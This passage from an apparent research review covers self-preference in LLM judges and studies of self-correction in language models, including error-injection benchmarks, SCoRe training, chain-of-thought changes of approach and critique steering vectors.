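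The researchers instead held the answers fixed and compared judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with an average of 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others. The extra support from a family's own judge was therefore about 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Across the four families, smaller judges favoured their own family's answers by 4.6 points and larger ones by 6.7, but a rerun of the smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6, so judge size had no clear effect.

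Familiarity may explain much of this preference. The average probabilities that Awuni and colleagues report imply that an answer's opening was more predictable to judges from the same family, with a perplexity of about 2, than to other judges, with a perplexity of about 4. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the estimated preference for same-family answers by 61%. They warn that predictability may not cause 61% of the preference, because shared training could make text both more predictable and more appealing to a judge. Adding human verdicts on quality didn't reduce the estimated preference, but the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

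Medical judges also seem to favour answers from their own model family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it can't separate family preference from self-preference. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, and the average weighted both answers equally, it would have been about 0.6, half the average self-preference of 1.22 places. The higher figure suggests that judges favoured the other answer from their family almost as much as their own.

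### How the causes could combine

More than one of these explanations could be true at once. A judge might recognise its own text because the text is predictable to it, then score it higher because of that recognition. Predictability could also raise scores directly, and agreement with the text's claims could raise them even if the text were completely reworded. The label experiments show that perceived authorship can affect scores, but they don't show that judges infer authorship on their own when text is unlabelled.

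An experiment could separate these paths by using predictable and less predictable versions of the same answer that human raters judge equally good. Each judge model would score both versions with an "own" label, an "other" label and no label. If predictability raises scores only by leading the judge to identify the text as its own, a believable "other" label should remove the predictable version's advantage. If predictability raises scores directly, the advantage should remain under every label. Repeating the test with correct and incorrect answers would show whether shared beliefs add to the effect. Testing several sizes from one model family would show which of these causes changes with size.

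## Error-injection and training experiments on self-correction

Chae and colleagues' judges scored a text higher when a label named the judge as its author. Apparent authorship also affects whether a model corrects a mistake. Error-injection experiments test this by placing the same mistake once in the model's own answer and once in a user's message. Ordinary models correct far more of the mistakes that seem to come from a user, but further training can nearly eliminate this difference without adding parameters. Models find it much harder to correct mistakes they generated themselves than injected ones, whether the mistakes appear in their own answer or in a user's message.

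### The same mistake in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. In the simplest case, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one condition, Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the published example, the model ends its reply without comment in the first condition, but in the second it explains that the answer is 2.

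The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school-level maths problems with an error planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that a language model actually made. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy.

| Test | Error in own answer | Error in user's message | Own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School-level maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
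| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error ÷ accuracy after user's error)

Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the school-level errors in a user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own answers. Its blind spot, the proportional drop between these two rates, was 0.97, compared with an average of 0.645 across models and tests. A model can have a small blind spot because it corrects few errors in either place. On the harder maths, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B each corrected about 25% of the errors in their own answers, but Llama-3.3-70B's blind spot was only half as large because it corrected fewer of the user's errors than Qwen3-14B did.

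Besides authorship, the conditions differ in whether the model has to continue. It must reply to a user's message, but it can stop after a finished answer of its own. This may partly explain why adding "Wait" to the model's answer cut the blind spot by 89.3%, since the word forces the model to go on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every answer in the benchmark starts out wrong, so these words could not make a correct answer worse, as they might in ordinary use.

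Most closed services don't let outsiders write the start of a model's reply. Tsui could test two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, whose blind spots averaged 52.5% and 41.4%.

The gap matters much less for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have corrected some of those just by solving the problem again. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to planted errors on problems that the models can mostly solve.

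### Pointing out an error without changing the answer

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of authorship from the effect of having to reply. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's private reasoning and kept 30 tasks per setting where the model failed to correct it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the model's memory.

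Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when they also appeared as memory notes. At least one new label for the incorrect claim significantly raised the rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely raised it, so repetition wasn't the cause. For Qwen2.5-72B, putting the claim between neutral tags raised the rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and labeling it a memory note raised it to 70.0%, so nearly half of that increase came from separating the claim from the surrounding text.

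The final answers didn't reliably improve. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the labels mainly changed whether they named the error. Tsui scored final answers instead, which makes that gap more relevant to accuracy.

Neither result explains why so many refinement loops fail, because a loop that pastes the draft into a new request already resembles the condition where the error appears in a user's message. The blind spot is a bigger problem for a model that has to correct itself in the middle of an answer.

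### Size, design and reasoning mode

Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning using the same parameters, which makes them a good test of whether self-correction depends on size. The next table shows how often Tsui's models corrected errors in their own answers, as an average share across the three tests. The last two rows each pair an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from it.

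| Model | Design | Ordinary | With "Wait" | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | dense | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | dense | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 | MoE | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's rate by 85 points. In that mode, the four Qwen3 models' rates were within about five points of each other, even though the largest has nearly 17 times as many total parameters as the smallest.

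Size mattered more among ordinary models, but not consistently. The average rate rose from 29.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 55.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, and was also much higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one. But Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B, and far worse than the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

The five ordinary MoE models corrected 42% of these errors on average, compared with 22% for the nine dense models. This is weak evidence that the architecture itself makes a difference, because four of the five MoE models have over 100 billion total parameters and none of the dense models do. The fifth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed like the dense 14-billion-parameter model in both modes, as it did when revising text to an exact length.

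Chen, Su and colleagues found no gap between labels in the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It pointed out the planted error in every trial, though they ran only 10 to 13 trials per label.

### Learning from examples of correction

The difference probably comes from the text that models learn from after pre-training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training sets. The typical example in the sets for ordinary models had none, while the medians for two large sets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170.

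Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples from one of those two sets. The share of school-level errors it corrected in its own answers rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths. The blind spot fell by 76% on average. A little of that fall came from the model getting worse at correcting a user's errors on two of the three tests, rather than from better self-correction.

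DeepSeek's distilled models learned from R1's reasoning. On the harder maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version corrected 48.9% of the errors in its own answers and 49.1% of those in the user's, while the 70-billion-parameter version corrected 65.6% and 62.5%. Training almost removed the gap between correcting the model's own errors and the user's at both sizes, but the larger model corrected more of both.

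These examples came from a stronger model. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had already asked whether a model could learn from its own corrections alone. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at competition maths problems, telling it to fix any error but not whether there was one. They first trained the model to imitate good corrections, using either its own successful revisions or its wrong answers paired with right ones. Their method, SCoRe, instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer and a program rewards it if the answer is right.

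| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

### Why imitation failed, and what SCoRe changed

Imitation failed partly because the examples contained the old model's mistakes. As training went on, the model became better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it was making.

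The model could also learn not to revise at all. When examples in which both answers were right were added to the training data, the model trained on paired answers stopped changing wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to much the same behaviour. A model can earn a high reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, so this training does little to encourage revision.

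Kumar and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only the second attempt and penalised the model if its first attempts drifted away from those of the original model. The model therefore had to earn its reward by revising. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

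Reward for second attempt = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, the second attempt receives a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. When the reward for the first attempt is added, a wrong answer followed by a right one totals 3, while two right answers total only 2. This could encourage weak first attempts, but first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points on maths and fell by only 1.3 points on programming.

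Revision lowered the original model's maths accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4, which gives the paper's headline gain of 15.6 points. Most of that gain came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the 500 test problems, the original model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while the trained model corrected 29 and spoiled 7. The break-even point, the initial accuracy above which revision lowers the score, rose from about 24% to 86%.

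On programming problems, SCoRe mainly taught Gemini 1.0 Pro to fix wrong answers. The model's net gain from self-correction rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. The share of problems where it corrected a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share where it made a correct answer wrong fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%.

Both stages seem to help, though the evidence for each part is thin. The full method gained 4.4 points on maths, compared with 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus, but these differences amount to only 9 to 11 problems. Revision also used extra computation more effectively than independent sampling. With 32 answers per problem, voting among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising 16 drafts once each and then voting raised it by 10.5.

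SCoRe shows that training alone can turn harmful revision into useful revision, because each model had the same number of parameters before and after training. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare model sizes. Later work trains models to correct individual reasoning steps. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a model first learns to prefer correct steps, then to flag and replace a wrong step before continuing.

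### Changes of mind within one chain of thought

The reasoning a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, often contains phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such changes of approach help. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, cryptic crosswords or a sliding-block puzzle. They then used GPT-4o to detect changes of approach in more than a million chains of thought, and 6.3% contained one.

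For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers were right 2.6% of the time after a change of approach and 16.4% of the time otherwise. These pooled figures overstate the relative difference, because about 83% of the changes came from the sliding-block puzzle, which the model almost never solved. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Comparing answers to the same problem narrows that gap from 18 points to about 8. A model is more likely to change approach when its reasoning is already going wrong, so even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing approach lowers accuracy.

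Larger models showed the same pattern on maths. Qwen2.5-7B was right 28% of the time after a change of approach and 66% of the time otherwise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 46%. The crossword results are unusable because one table shows changes of approach helping by 10.5 points and another shows them hurting by 6.2.

The paper's results for DeepSeek-R1 are also doubtful. One table reports changes of approach in 4.96% of R1's answers, while the text gives at most 0.25%. The same table implies that R1 solved only about half the maths problems, although much smaller models distilled from it solve over 90% of that benchmark in other tests. Cut-off or misread answers could explain the low score.

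The researchers also prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider its answers, which raised its accuracy on maths from 32.2% to 40.6%. They argue that the model wasn't switching answers at random, because it corrected 50,574 and spoiled only 23,500. But it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and it corrected 23.3% of the wrong ones and spoiled 22.8% of the right ones. At those rates, accuracy improves only if it starts below about 50%, and Qwen2.5-7B would have lost accuracy. A second attempt without the prompt would be a fairer comparison than the first answer.

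Checks that come after a reasoning model has found an answer rarely change it. In *First Try Matters* (2025), over 90% of these checks confirmed the existing answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. Separate rounds of revision can even lower accuracy. In *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026), Self-Refine's prompts reduced R1's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 61%.

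### Corrections that the reasoning doesn't show

A reasoning model can also correct an error without writing that it has done so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started models' chains of thought with a simple arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, the error led a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model to end its reasoning with $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

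Such hidden corrections occurred on 55% to 78% of school-level problems for distilled R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models corrected the error openly less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the study, corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on competition maths. Whether a model corrects itself openly evidently depends more on its training than on its size.

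The same models seldom recovered from their own errors. When their reasoning on unaltered school-level problems ended in a wrong answer, the final answer was right 5% to 11% of the time (calculated from the published shares). This is close to the range Tsui found for natural errors in a different test. A model can easily overcome a planted error because it can usually solve the problem anyway, but its own errors often come from being unable to solve the problem.

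Difficulty has a similar effect on planted errors. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, altered one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. Its final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school-level maths, 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 64.5% when numbers were altered in difficult arithmetic. Errors spread less in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, which again suggests that training matters, since the two models are similar in size.

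### Internal signals of critique

To find what happens inside a model during a hidden correction, Phan and colleagues compared its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the activations over final answers that recovered from a planted error, then subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers. They call the result a critique vector. When they translated it into words, they got terms such as "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

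Adding the vector to a model's activations made the model better at finding errors, and subtracting it made the model worse. On school-level problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 77% normally, almost 90% with the vector added and just over 50% with it subtracted. The effect appeared in all four models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Gains on ordinary problems are much less certain. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school-level maths from 57.7% to 62.9%, but another table in the paper lists the unaltered model at 96.0% on the same benchmark. The steering runs sampled more randomly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On competition tests with 30 problems each, most of the gains amounted to a single problem.

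Tsui found a different internal signal by comparing activations when the same error appeared in the model's answer and in a user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user-message state raised the share of school-level errors it corrected in its own answers from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Shifting them in a random direction had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along the user-message direction, so the word must work mainly in some other way.

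In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open-weight models corrected fewer than 40% of their errors even when shown where the errors were. The paper calls detection the main bottleneck, but this low rate suggests that repair is a serious limit too.

Correcting an error may not be enough on very hard problems. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired single wrong steps in failed attempts and let the model continue. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points on graduate-level science questions, but by only 1.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, where the models made further errors after the repair.
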